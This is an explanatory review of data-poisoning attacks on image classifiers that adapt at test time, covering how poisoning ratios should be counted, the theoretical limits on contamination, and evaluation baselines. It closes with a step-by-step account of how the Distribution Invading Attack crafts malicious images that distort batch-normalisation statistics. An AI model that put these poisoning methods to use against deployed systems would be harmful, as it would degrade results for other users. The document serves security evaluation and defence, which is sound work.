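# How much damage can a small share of poisoned data do to adaptive models, and how should security evaluations weigh it?

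## What a poisoning ratio measures and how adaptive models learn in use

Most machine-learning models keep the same parameters (the numbers learned in training) after deployment, and their result for one input does not depend on what anyone else submits. An adaptive model's parameters or internal statistics continue to change in response to data it receives after deployment. Examples include a spam filter that retrains on its users' reports and an image classifier that adjusts to fog or a dirty lens.

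Because of this adjustment, anyone who can submit data to an adaptive model can also affect how it treats other people's inputs. A poisoned sample is an input that an attacker has crafted so that learning from it harms the model's behaviour on other inputs. The poisoning ratio is the fraction of samples in a stated pool that are poisoned.

Researchers disagree about whether a small share of poisoned samples can cause a large loss of accuracy, and about how much weight security evaluations should give such attacks. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, first demonstrated such an attack on image classifiers that adapt in use, using a method they named the Distribution Invading Attack. Summarizing the early attacks, *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) claims that only a few poisoned samples can substantially degrade such classifiers. Su, Li and colleagues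 (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, reply that earlier experiments gave the attacker too many advantages and that the risk may be overstated. The disagreement is partly factual, but much of it comes from differences in which inputs authors count in the denominator of the poisoning ratio and which model they use as the baseline. A careless choice of denominator alone can inflate a headline figure fiftyfold.

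### How test-time adaptation works

Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it has to classify, so that it can handle data unlike its training data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced TENT, a widely used TTA method that relies on the batch-normalisation layers already present in many image networks.

Such a network passes each image through a series of layers, each of which produces many channels of numbers that respond to different features of the image. A batch-normalisation layer centres and rescales every channel, x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the channel's mean and σ its standard deviation. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learned in training, x′ = γx̄ + β. In a frozen model, μ and σ are stored values from the training data. If the training images were sharp and the new ones are foggy, the stored values no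 longer match the new images' statistics, and every later layer receives numbers in a range it did not train on.

TENT handles this as follows:

1. A batch of unlabelled images arrives (200 at a time in the experiments of Wu and colleagues).
2. At each normalisation layer in turn, the model computes μ and σ from this batch and uses them in place of the training values, which TENT throws away.
3. The network produces, for each image, a probability p for every class c. From these TENT computes the entropy, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), which is zero when all the probability sits on one class and largest when the probability is spread evenly.
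4. One gradient step changes γ and β in the direction that lowers the average entropy of the batch. These make up less than 1% of the parameters, and everything else stays fixed.

Step 4 is called entropy minimisation, and it makes the model more confident in its predictions. There are no labels to learn from, but confidence can stand in for correctness because, as Wang and colleagues found, confident predictions on corrupted images are more often correct. When the model is confidently wrong, however, the update strengthens the mistake.

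By default, TENT predicts before the gradient step, so the new γ and β take effect only with the next batch. Wu and colleagues describe a version that updates first and then predicts. In both versions, the recomputed μ and σ affect the current batch.

One user's input can therefore change another user's result in two ways. The faster way is through μ and σ. As an invented example, suppose that in one channel the 190 ordinary images in a batch have values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker submits ten images that each produce a value of 10. The batch mean moves to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4, so an ordinary image whose value was 1 now has a normalised value of about 0.2 instead of 1. Each later layer then computes its own statistics from distorted values. The slower way is through γ and β. The poisoned images contribute to the gradient step that updates these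 parameters, and the changes remain in place for later batches.

Methods that adapt to a single image at a time avoid the problem because they treat each input independently. Wu and colleagues exclude them from their study for that reason, and note that they usually perform worse than methods that use a whole batch. A batch carries information about the conditions in which the pictures were taken, but using that information makes inputs affect one another.

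### What adaptation gains without an attacker

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are small pictures in ten classes. Each corruption is applied at five levels of severity. CIFAR-100-C does the same with pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet-C with larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

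In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran three methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same classifier. BN-adapt only recomputes μ and σ. TENT adds the gradient step. EATA also filters out unreliable or redundant images before that step and penalizes forgetting. Compared with the unadapted classifier, BN-adapt raised average accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, TENT by 13.3 and EATA by 12.3. The gain was larger when the images were more heavily corrupted. TENT raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 56.5% to 81.4% at severity 5.

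About nine tenths of TENT's gain comes from recomputing the statistics. An operator worried about poisoning can drop the gradient step and lose little accuracy on this benchmark, but dropping the recomputed statistics would remove most of the reason to adapt. Those statistics are also how a poisoned image affects the rest of its own batch.

Adaptation can also reduce accuracy without any poisoning. Each method was less accurate than the frozen classifier on six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast where the frozen classifier was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses there are small (1.1 points for TENT at the lowest level of brightness change). An evaluator who tests an attack only under such conditions should subtract these losses before attributing damage to the attack.

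The bigger worry is drift, in which a model that learns from its own predictions may accumulate errors over a long deployment. A long evaluation could mistake this for poisoning. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested for drift with a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six corruptions at severity 5, without resetting the model. They saw no collapse, and TENT's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that corruption returned after 160 batches of others.

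This is reassuring about little beyond TENT on this stream. BN-adapt recomputes its statistics from every batch and carries nothing forward, so it could not have drifted. EATA barely adapted, probably because of how its redundancy filter was set, and its accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of BN-adapt's on average. The filter discarded any image whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to a running average. With ten classes, once that average is spread evenly across them, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32, so almost nothing can pass.

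By contrast, *RDumb* (2023) reported that every adaptation technique then in use collapsed in some continual setting and ended up worse than a model that does not adapt. Resetting the model to its starting state at intervals did better. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, describe a collapsed model as one that assigns all inputs to a few classes. They argue that the standard benchmarks are unsuitable for testing long-term stability, and they use harder streams. One stream repeats four ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, chosen because the unadapted model classifies less than 10% of those images correctly.

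The two findings are probably compatible. Most of the predictions that TENT sharpened on the CIFAR-10-C stream were correct. On the streams of Lim and colleagues, the model's predictions are mostly wrong at the start, and sharpening wrong predictions begins the collapse. A poisoning experiment therefore needs a control run with the same model, stream and duration but no attacker.

### What the ratio divides by

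Ten malicious images give a poisoning ratio of 5% in a batch of 200 and 0.1% in a stream of 10,000. Both figures are correct, but readers could draw very different conclusions from them about how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

Consider the method that only recomputes statistics, on ImageNet-C. When Wu and colleagues put ten malicious images into each batch of 200, benign error (the share of untouched inputs from ordinary users that the model misclassifies) rose by 19.2 percentage points. They attacked every batch, so the ratio was 5% of the batch and 5% of the stream as well. Now imagine an attacker who hits one batch out of fifty. In that batch the model makes about 36 or 37 extra mistakes on the 190 ordinary images. Over the whole stream, with its 9,990 ordinary images, benign error rises by about 0.37 points. One may say that 5% poison cost 19.2 points, or that 0.1% poison cost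 0.37 points. What one may not do is pair the 0.1% with the 19.2, which makes the attack look fifty times as efficient as it was. (With TENT the sum is harder, because the altered γ and β stay in place, and the later batches belong in the count too.)

The 0.1% attack requires the attacker to know or control which inputs the model will process together. Wu and colleagues point out that if the operator shuffles incoming images into batches at random, an attacker who wants to supply 5% of the victim's batch on average has to supply 5% of the entire test set.

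Batch size also changes the poisoning ratio, and operators often choose it based on memory or delay rather than security. A single malicious image is 3.1% of a batch of 32 but 0.2% of a batch of 512, so the larger batch dilutes a fixed number of poisoned inputs by a factor of sixteen. Batch size had little effect on BN-adapt's accuracy, which varied by less than 1.5 points when Guha Majumdar and Saha tried batches of 32, 128 and 512.

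Su and colleagues calculate the attacker's share over the whole stream. They count every query the attacker submits, poisoned or not, and set the share at 50% unless they state otherwise. They also vary the timing, either spreading the poisoned batches evenly or concentrating them in a short burst. The ratio over the stream is the same either way, but the ratio during the burst is far higher.

### Which harm, and compared with what

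In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the share of attempts in which the model gives one chosen image the wrong label that the attacker picked, while Su and colleagues use it to mean the error rate on benign images. The two measures can differ widely at the same poisoning ratio. With ten malicious images in 200, on ImageNet-C with recomputed statistics, the attack on a single chosen image succeeded 99.5% of the time, while the attack on all benign images raised their error rate from 48.0% to 67.2%. A reader who mistakes the 99.5% for a loss of accuracy will think the model has stopped working altogether.

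Percentage points and relative changes can rank the same results in opposite orders. That rise on ImageNet-C is 19.2 points, or 40% of the starting error. On CIFAR-10-C, the same ratio raised benign error from 10.7% to 15.7%, which is 5 points but 46% of the starting error. Points are the safer choice because they translate directly into the number of extra people who get a wrong answer.

The measured damage also depends on the baseline. An attack can make an adapting model worse than it would otherwise be and still leave it much better than a model that never adapts. Su and colleagues report error rates for all three cases: no adaptation, adaptation without an attack, and adaptation under attack. The figures below are for TENT at the highest severity, with poisoned batches spread evenly through the stream. They come from a version of the Distribution Invading Attack that Su and colleagues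 restricted so that the attacker sees neither the live model nor other users' images.

| Benchmark | Never adapts | Adapts, no attack | Adapts, attacked | Change from unattacked (points) | Change from never adapting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.8% | 19.7% | 26.0% | +6.3 | −17.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.2% | 60.3% | 74.8% | +14.5 | +28.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.1% | 63.5% | 67.2% | +3.7 | −14.9 |

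On CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, an operator under this attack would still do better to keep adapting the model than to freeze it. On CIFAR-100-C, however, TENT was already 14 points worse than the frozen model with no attacker present, so adaptation itself accounts for half of the 28.6 points. Su and colleagues run the corruptions one after another on a continually adapting model, and the result looks like the drift that Lim and colleagues describe. One older poisoning method in the same comparison even lowered TENT's error on CIFAR-100-C, from 60.3% to 33.9%, presumably because it interrupted the drift.

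An evaluation needs to compare the attacked model with both the unattacked model, to measure the attacker's effect, and a model that never adapts, to help decide whether to deploy adaptation at all.

One way to compare attacks at different ratios is to divide the rise in benign error, in percentage points, by the poisoning ratio in per cent, which gives the damage per point. Both numbers must refer to the same pool of data. The hypothetical attack on one batch in fifty scores 3.8 when measured on the batch and 3.7 on the stream, but dividing the batch's rise in error by the stream's poisoning ratio gives a misleading 192. Damage per point is also not a fixed property of the model. In the indiscriminate attacks of Wu and colleagues on ImageNet-C with recomputed statistics, it was 3.8 at ratios of 2.5% and 5% and fell to 3.1 at 10%. On CIFAR-10-C it stayed near 0.9 or 1 between 5% and 20%.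 These figures do not justify extrapolating to a ratio of 0.01%, and at very high ratios damage per point shrinks because error cannot pass 100%.

### Kinds of attacker

An attacker may try to raise the error on all benign inputs (an indiscriminate attack) or to change the output for one chosen input or class of inputs (a targeted attack). Wu and colleagues add a stealthy version of the targeted attack, which changes the chosen result while keeping accuracy steady on other inputs. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) takes this further with an attack that makes the model misclassify only inputs carrying a particular trigger. An operator who monitors average accuracy would have a fair chance of noticing an indiscriminate attack but very little chance of noticing this one.

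Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker sees the model's current parameters. Wu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can also read the benign images in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but who has no access to the training data and, in most of the experiments, need not know which adaptation method is running. A grey-box attacker knows only the architecture and the starting parameters, which is realistic when an operator has downloaded a public model. Su and colleagues argue for the grey-box assumption because the updates happen on the provider's servers, where outsiders cannot see them. They also require the attacker to act while other people are using the model, and rule out poisoning it before adaptation begins.

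The threat level of an evaluation is the combination of data share, knowledge, access and persistence that it grants the attacker. An evaluation can be stricter on one of these and looser on another. The perturbation bound, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, is another such setting. Wu and colleagues mostly allow any valid image, but in some experiments they impose a bound of 8/255 (about 0.03), at which the altered image looks almost identical to the original. Su and colleagues use a bound of 0.3, nearly ten times as large. Their attacker knows less than the insider of Wu and colleagues but supplies half of the traffic, while the insider's indiscriminate attacks use 2.5% to 20% of each batch.

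## What theory says about the damage a small share of bad data can do

A poisoned sample can have an effect far out of proportion to its share of the data because models compute many averages, and one extreme value can move an average as far as many moderate ones. One channel of one normalisation layer is enough to show the effect.

### One channel of a normalisation layer

In the invented channel described earlier, benign images produce activations (a layer's output values) with mean 0 and variance 1. An attacker who sets 5% of the batch's activations to 10 shrinks a benign activation of 1 to about 0.2. The batch mean rises to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, or 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 − 0.25 = 5.7, so the standard deviation is about 2.39. The benign activation of 1 is therefore normalized to (1 − 0.5)/2.39, or about 0.21.

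The shift in the mean alone would have left that activation at 0.5, and the inflated variance accounts for the rest of the change. In general the variance is (1 − b)(1 + bv²), and small shares are dangerous because v is squared. An attacker with 0.5% of the batch can produce nearly the same variance by sending values about 3.2 times as large. As v grows without limit, every benign activation approaches the same normalised value, −√(b/(1 − b)), or about −0.23 at a 5% share, so in the limit the channel carries no information about the benign images.

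If the layer uses the median instead of the mean, and 5% of the values are far above the rest, then 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%, of the benign activations fall below the batch median. For normally distributed activations, that puts the median at about 0.07, whether the attacker's values are 10 or 10 million. The standard deviation can also be replaced, with the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median), which rises by about 6%. With both replacements, a benign activation of 1 comes out at about 0.88.

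### Contamination and breakdown points

Statisticians describe poisoned data with a contamination model, in which the data come from the mixture (1 − b)P + bQ. Here b is the share of bad data, P is the honest distribution, and Q is any distribution the attacker chooses. Stronger versions let the attacker see the honest data first, or replace honest points instead of adding to them.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of contaminated data that can push it arbitrarily far. This share is effectively zero for the mean and the standard deviation, since a single bad value is enough however large the sample. It is 50% for the median and the median absolute deviation.

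A high breakdown point does not guarantee a small error. In the example above, the median moves to 0.97 when the attacker holds 40% of the batch and to about 2.1 at 49%. An error of two standard deviations does not count as breakdown, but a classifier that depends on the estimate may well have stopped working. A breakdown point of zero does not imply unlimited harm either, because pixel values have a fixed range and the layers before a normalisation layer limit the values an image can produce there.

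Median batch normalisation applies the idea to each of the many channels in a real network's layer. If an attacker could shift the medians of 512 channels by 0.066 each, the vector of medians would move by 0.066 × √512, or about 1.5. Robustness in each channel therefore doesn't guarantee that the layer as a whole is robust.

### The least error an attacker can force

Breakdown points concern estimates such as a mean. The classic limit for classification errors comes from Kearns and Li's 1988 paper *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework. A PAC learner must, with high probability, find a rule whose error is below some ε, whatever the true rule is and however the examples are distributed. Kearns and Li add an adversary. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a probability b that the adversary supplies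 any example it likes. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and it has unlimited computing power.

One theorem shows that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the share of bad data, b, reaches ε/(1 + ε). An attacker who controls a share b can therefore force an error of at least b/(1 − b), which is 1.0% when b is 1%, 5.3% when b is 5% and 25% when b is 20%.

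The proof constructs two cases that have different correct labels but produce identical data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates it with a single contested input. Suppose one kind of input makes up 5.26% of the honest data, and nothing else in the data bears on its label. Out of 10,000 examples, 9,500 are honest, and 500 of those are of the contested kind with the correct label. The adversary supplies the other 500, all of the same kind but with the opposite label. The learner sees 500 examples with each label, and would see the same data if the opposite label were correct, so more data or computation can't help. If the learner picks the wrong label, it errs on 5.26% of honest inputs.

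A learner that flips a coin on each contested input would err on only half of them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that randomised learners can approach an error of half of b/(1 − b), about 2.6% at a 5% share, and that none can do better in general. This probably explains why another survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), puts the tolerable share at 2ε/(1 + 2ε), since setting that share to b and solving for ε gives the same error. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for randomised rules, but the coin flip is a counterexample to that claim with the constant they give, so the 5.3% limit applies only to learners that commit to one answer per input.

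The theorem requires a set of candidate rules that Kearns and Li call distinct. This means that for some two rules in the set, there is one input both label positive, one both label negative, and two on which they disagree in opposite directions. Almost any useful set of rules qualifies. The theorem also requires the learner to cope with every distribution of inputs, which is a more demanding condition. The adversary can therefore choose the distribution that suits it best, where contested inputs appear at just the right frequency and there is no other evidence about their labels. With real photographs, similar pictures provide such evidence, so an attacker who controls 5% of the data may cause less than 5.3% error.

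A learner may also do much worse than the best possible one. But one that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements in a large sample has a matching ceiling on its error. The true rule disagrees with at most a share b of the sample, so the best-fitting rule does too. Even if all its disagreements fall on the honest examples, which make up 1 − b of the sample, its error is at most b/(1 − b). This ceiling assumes that the honest data is correctly labeled and that the true rule is among the candidates, and finding the best-fitting rule may take an impractical amount of time.

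Test-time adaptation uses no labels and does not perform this search. When Wu and colleagues poisoned 5% of each ImageNet-C batch, benign error rose by 19.2 percentage points, more than three times the 5.3%. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits what the best learner can guarantee on the worst distribution and does not predict how a particular model will perform.

Two other results in the same paper suggest that the learner's information matters about as much as the attacker's share. If errors only flip labels at random, a learner can still learn some useful sets of rules at any error rate below 50%. The limit is far stricter when a malicious adversary faces a learner that sees only positive examples. For rules that require some combination of n yes-or-no features, a learner can guarantee error below ε only if the bad share is less than ε/(n − 1). With 20 features, an adversary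 who controls 0.5% of the examples can prevent the learner from guaranteeing error below 9.5% with high confidence. The n − 1 factor doesn't carry over to a model that adapts without any labels, but it is a reason not to treat b/(1 − b) as typical.

### The share needed to reach chosen parameters

Kearns and Li let the attacker pick the distribution, whereas Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) fix the clean training data. Their paper, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculates how much poisoned data an attacker must add to make the model learn a chosen set of bad parameters. They had noticed that adding three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones lowered a small network's accuracy on MNIST (pictures of handwritten digits) by only 1.1 points, yet overwriting the same network's parameters directly, with a change of similar size, lowered it far more. Either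 the attacks were badly optimised or something prevents poisoned data from producing those parameters.

The ratio r is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The poisoned share of all the data is b = r/(1 + r), so r = 0.03 is 2.9% and r = 1 is 50%.

Training converges where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Let g(clean) and g(poison) be the average gradients of the loss at the target parameters w, and let r be the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The attacker needs g(clean) + r·g(poison) = 0, so whether a small r is enough depends on how large a gradient each poisoned example can produce. In least-squares regression that gradient is unbounded, so any r above zero is enough to reach any target. This is stronger than a breakdown point of zero, because the attacker can choose the final parameters as well as how far they move.

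Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, behaves differently. When w classifies the clean data badly, training on those data tends to shrink w, with a strength equal to the inner product of w and g(clean). A poisoned example can counter this with a strength of at most about 0.28, so the attacker needs r of at least ⟨w, g(clean)⟩/0.28. Lu and colleagues prove that this threshold is exact for linear classifiers when the attacker may use any input. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, their attack cut accuracy from 100% to 0% once r reached the threshold, but not below it.

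The threshold applies to one set of target parameters, and other parameters can do the same damage with less poisoned data, so it is not a safe level of contamination. If the target parameters give every clean example a score of −2, where any negative score is a wrong answer, the formula requires r = 6.3, or 630 poisoned examples per 100 clean. If the same parameters are made a hundred times smaller, the scores become −0.02 and every clean example is still wrong, but the required r falls to 0.036, or 3.6 per 100. The attacker then needs inputs a hundred times as large. As in the normalisation layer, extreme values make up for a small share of poisoned data, and a limit on input size prevents this.

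Lu and colleagues built attacks with a method they call Gradient Canceling. They started with damaging model parameters, adjusted the poisoned inputs until the gradients from the clean and poisoned data nearly cancelled at those parameters, and then retrained each model from scratch. The table compares the resulting loss of test accuracy, in percentage points, with the loss from an earlier attack.

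| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Earlier attack, r = 0.03 | Gradient Canceling, r = 0.03 | Gradient Canceling, r = 1 | Estimated threshold for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 1.15 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 1.29 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 1.08 |

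The results show that the older attacks were badly optimised, so anyone who judged the risk from them would have underestimated it. They also show that the threshold offers little protection. At r = 0.03 the attacker is far below it and can't reach the target parameters, but a model that moves part of the way towards them still loses much of its accuracy. For ResNet-18, the damage per percentage point of poisoned data is 4.7 at a poisoning ratio of 2.9% and 0.37 at 50%, so the first few per cent do most of the harm.

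Several things limit how far these numbers apply to deployed systems. The attacker knows the architecture and has the clean training data. Many of the poisoned inputs also lie outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the loss at r = 0.03 fell from 22.8 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the small convolutional network. Finally, the thresholds for the three neural networks are estimates. For networks, the theory gives only a necessary condition, and the minimum it proves is about four times lower than the reported threshold for ten classes and eleven times lower on TinyImageNet. Lu and colleagues report the higher figures because these predicted their results better.

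### What repeated updates add

The results so far cover a single batch or a single round of training, but an adaptive model keeps updating. Many systems smooth their updates with a moving average, for example by keeping 0.999 of the old value of a statistic and adding 0.001 of the new one. If every new value carries the same bias Δ, the bias shifts the average by Δ(1 − 0.999ⁿ) after n batches. That is 9.5% of Δ after 100 batches, 50% after about 690 and 63% after 1,000, and it approaches 100% as updates continue.

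If the attacker poisons 5% of every batch in the channel above and the layer keeps moving averages of its mean and variance, a benign activation of 1 comes out at 0.79 after 100 batches, 0.34 after 1,000 and eventually 0.21. A layer without smoothing reaches 0.21 at once. The delay gives the operator time to notice and forces the attacker to use more poisoned data. With batches of 200, the first 100 batches take 1,000 poisoned images and achieve only about a quarter of the eventual effect on that activation. Periodic resets limit the damage further. If the model returns to its starting state every 100 batches, its averages move at most 9.5% of the way to their fully poisoned values. But slow updating alone doesn't cancel a sustained attack, and it also slows recovery. After the attack stops, 100 clean batches remove less than a tenth of the accumulated bias.

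Smoothing works much better against a brief attack. If the attacker hits one batch in fifty, the moving average settles near 2% of Δ. A layer that normalises each batch by its own statistics is exposed to that batch's poisoning ratio, while a slow moving average is exposed to roughly the ratio over the whole stream. An evaluator should therefore find out how the model averages before deciding whether to measure the poisoned share per batch or over the whole stream.

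The possible bias again depends on the size of each poisoned value. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analyses a detector that keeps a running centre of normal traffic and rejects anything beyond a fixed radius from it. An attacker can pull the centre away by placing points at the edge of the accepted region, but honest traffic pulls it back harder the further it moves. If the attacker controls a share b of the traffic, the expected displacement levels off at b/(1 − b) radii. At 5% that is about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts, and simulated attacks at that share followed the predicted curve. The formula matches that of Kearns and Li because both use the ratio of the attacker's share to the honest share. However, this bound does not apply to a learner without a rejection rule, because the rule limits how far each poisoned point can move the centre.

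### Continual learning under poisoning

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines when a model that keeps learning under attack can still arrive at the right answer. The model receives labelled tasks one after another. On each task, it minimises the loss on the new data plus a penalty for moving away from its previous parameters. This penalty, which the defender can choose separately for each task, plays the same role as the 0.999 above. The attacker sees the current model and data and can perturb an attacked task by an expected squared amount of up to M.

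They classify attacks by three properties. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to the total, T, and infrequent if K stays fixed however long learning continues. It is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T. It is shifted if the perturbation has a non-zero average, so it pushes in a consistent direction.

The negative result is that for some learning problems no choice of penalty guarantees convergence under frequent shifted attacks, or under frequent unbounded ones even without a shift. The proof uses a model with a single parameter, whose error follows

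error(t) = c(t) × error(t − 1) + (1 − c(t)) × (noise + perturbation),

where the defender picks each c(t) between 0 and 1. Let the attacker add the same Δ to every task. If the defender keeps c(t) so close to 1 that the starting error never fades, the model fails to learn even without an attacker. If the starting error does fade, the expected error tends to Δ. Any setting that lets the model learn from honest data also lets it learn the attacker's shift. The second case works differently. Averaging T tasks can reduce the variance of random noise by a factor of T at most, so an attacker whose noise variance grows with T loses nothing to the averaging.

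Hu and Duan conclude that no defence succeeds when an attacker poisons a constant proportion of tasks in either of these ways. In their proof, the attacker poisons every task, and a defence fails if the error does not shrink to zero. If the attacker instead shifts a random 5% of tasks by Δ, the same equation gives an expected error that settles at 0.05Δ. The error still does not shrink to zero, but the harm is proportional to the share of tasks poisoned and is small unless Δ is large.

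One positive result covers infrequent attacks of any size. Hu and Duan propose a check that compares two consecutive updates in a way that removes the influence of earlier ones, and discards both if they differ too much. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the remaining error is then of order K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number. Ten poisoned tasks therefore matter less as T grows, but if a constant percentage of tasks is poisoned, such as 5%, the bound grows with T and guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes linear regression with the same true parameters in every task, and an attacker who alters only the labels.

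The error falls in proportion to 1/T under frequent attacks with bounded noise and no shift. An existing penalty already achieves that rate. The new one improves the constant by spreading the damage over several directions in parameter space, rather than letting it concentrate in the weakest one. The proof covers a special case in which the tasks share the same principal directions and the set of vulnerable directions doesn't change over time.

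The main experiment splits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks and poisons ten of them. A frozen, pretrained network turns each image into 768 numbers, and only a linear classifier on top learns. In each poisoned task, the attacker adds 10 to all 768 numbers for every image. The check detected every attack, and accuracy stayed close to that of a run without an attacker. It also detected every attack on a small network that learned CIFAR-10 from scratch. Two standard continual-learning methods without the check learned more slowly under attack. With the frozen network, though, their accuracy stayed fairly steady, so an operator watching only accuracy might not have noticed the attack.

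This is good evidence that the check works against crude attacks. But ten per cent of the data is not a very small share, and a shift of 10 in every feature is very conspicuous. The experiment also doesn't directly test the theorem, because it altered features and the theorem concerns altered labels. An attacker who knows the threshold and stays just below it would be harder to stop. One side result is relevant to practice. The method that stores old clean examples and mixes them into each new task held up better than the other standard method when the attacker hit ten tasks, but worse when noise reached every task.

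### What remains undetermined for deep networks

When a normalised activation is 0.21 instead of 1, the number of benign images that change class depends on how near they lie to a decision boundary and on what the later layers do with the distortion. If every channel that feeds the final decision shrank by the same factor, the ranking of the classes might not change at all, but a much smaller shift in a single channel could overturn a close decision. The theorems don't cover these effects. They also don't establish how large an activation a valid image can produce in a given layer, and the normalisation example depends heavily on that size.

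Lu and colleagues' threshold describes where training can converge. TENT takes one gradient step per batch and may never converge, so the damage depends on how far a few steps can move γ and β. That distance depends on the learning rate and the path of the updates, as well as on the balance between the clean and poisoned gradients. In a deep network, even if those gradients cancel at some point, training may never reach it.

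The most serious gap concerns the effect of honest data. In the centroid detector and in the equation of Hu and Duan, honest examples always pull the model back towards the truth, which keeps the harm in proportion to the attacker's share. Entropy minimisation doesn't guarantee this, because an honest image pulls the model towards whatever the model already predicts for that image. Once poisoning has changed that prediction, the honest image may reinforce the error. A small share of poisoned data could then start a decline that the honest data completes, or its effect could fade if most predictions remain correct, as they did on the CIFAR-10-C stream of Guha Majumdar and Saha. For now, only experiments can settle which happens at a given poisoning ratio.

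## Laboratory attacks with full sight of the model

Wu and colleagues released the first experiments on poisoning test-time adaptation in January 2023, with an attack they called the Distribution Invading Attack. They assume the white-box insider described earlier, who can also read the other users' images. When the aim is to raise everyone's error, this attacker also has the correct label of each of those images. Very few real attackers have all of this, so the results don't show how likely an attack is. They do show how much damage a small share of poisoned data can do when the attacker has this much information.

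### How the Distribution Invading Attack builds its images

The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem is to choose pixels for the malicious images so that the adapted model makes the desired mistakes. But the model adapts to a batch that contains those images, so every change to a pixel also changes the model. The inner problem is to work out what the model will become. Wu and colleagues handle both with a loop that the attacker runs on a private copy of the model:

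1. Put the current malicious images into a batch with the other users' images.
2. Run the batch through the network and compute the new mean and standard deviation at each normalisation layer.
3. Optionally, simulate the gradient step that the victim's adaptation method would take on γ and β.
4. Compute a loss. In a targeted attack, the loss is low when the model gives the chosen image the attacker's label. In an indiscriminate attack, it is low when the model is wrong about the benign images.
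5. Change each pixel of the malicious images by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, keep the result within the valid range, and return to step 1. Wu and colleagues ran 500 rounds.

Most of the experiments skip step 3. Including it took about ten times as much computation and usually changed the success rate of targeted attacks by less than one percentage point. The attack therefore works almost entirely through the batch statistics, which is why the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's adaptation method. Skipping step 3 works less well when the gradient step is large. With a learning rate five times higher, the success rate of targeted attacks against TENT on ImageNet-C at a 2.5% poisoning ratio fell from 75.7% to 52.0%.

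The main experiments use batches of 200 images at corruption severity 3. Each batch is a separate trial, which gives 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C.

### Changing the result for one chosen image

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model assigned the attacker's label to the chosen image. The first figure in each cell is for a model that only recomputes its normalisation statistics, and the figure in brackets is for TENT.

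| Benchmark | 2.5% poisoned | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | – | 25.9 (23.2) | 55.5 (45.7) | 92.8 (83.9) |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 46.8 (26.4) | 93.7 (72.8) | 100 (100) |
| ImageNet-C | 80.8 (75.7) | 99.5 (98.7) | 100 (100) | – |

Without an attack, the CIFAR-10-C model would predict a given wrong label only about 1% of the time, because its 10.7% error rate is split among nine wrong labels. The attack's 25.9% success rate is therefore a real effect, but it is far below the near-certain success on ImageNet-C at the same ratio.

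Wu and colleagues first suspected that networks with more normalisation layers are easier to attack. On CIFAR-10-C with 20% malicious data, the attack succeeded 79.1% of the time against a VGG network with 16 such layers and 92.8% against a ResNet with 28. With 5% malicious data, it succeeded more often against the VGG (41.7%) than the ResNet (25.9%), so they narrowed the claim to attacks with enough malicious data. The model's confidence in its answer probably matters too, because when it is barely right about an image, a small shift in the statistics is enough to change its answer. On ImageNet-C with 2.5% malicious data, the attack always succeeded on images with defocus blur but only 48% of the time on images with altered brightness, which are the easiest to classify.

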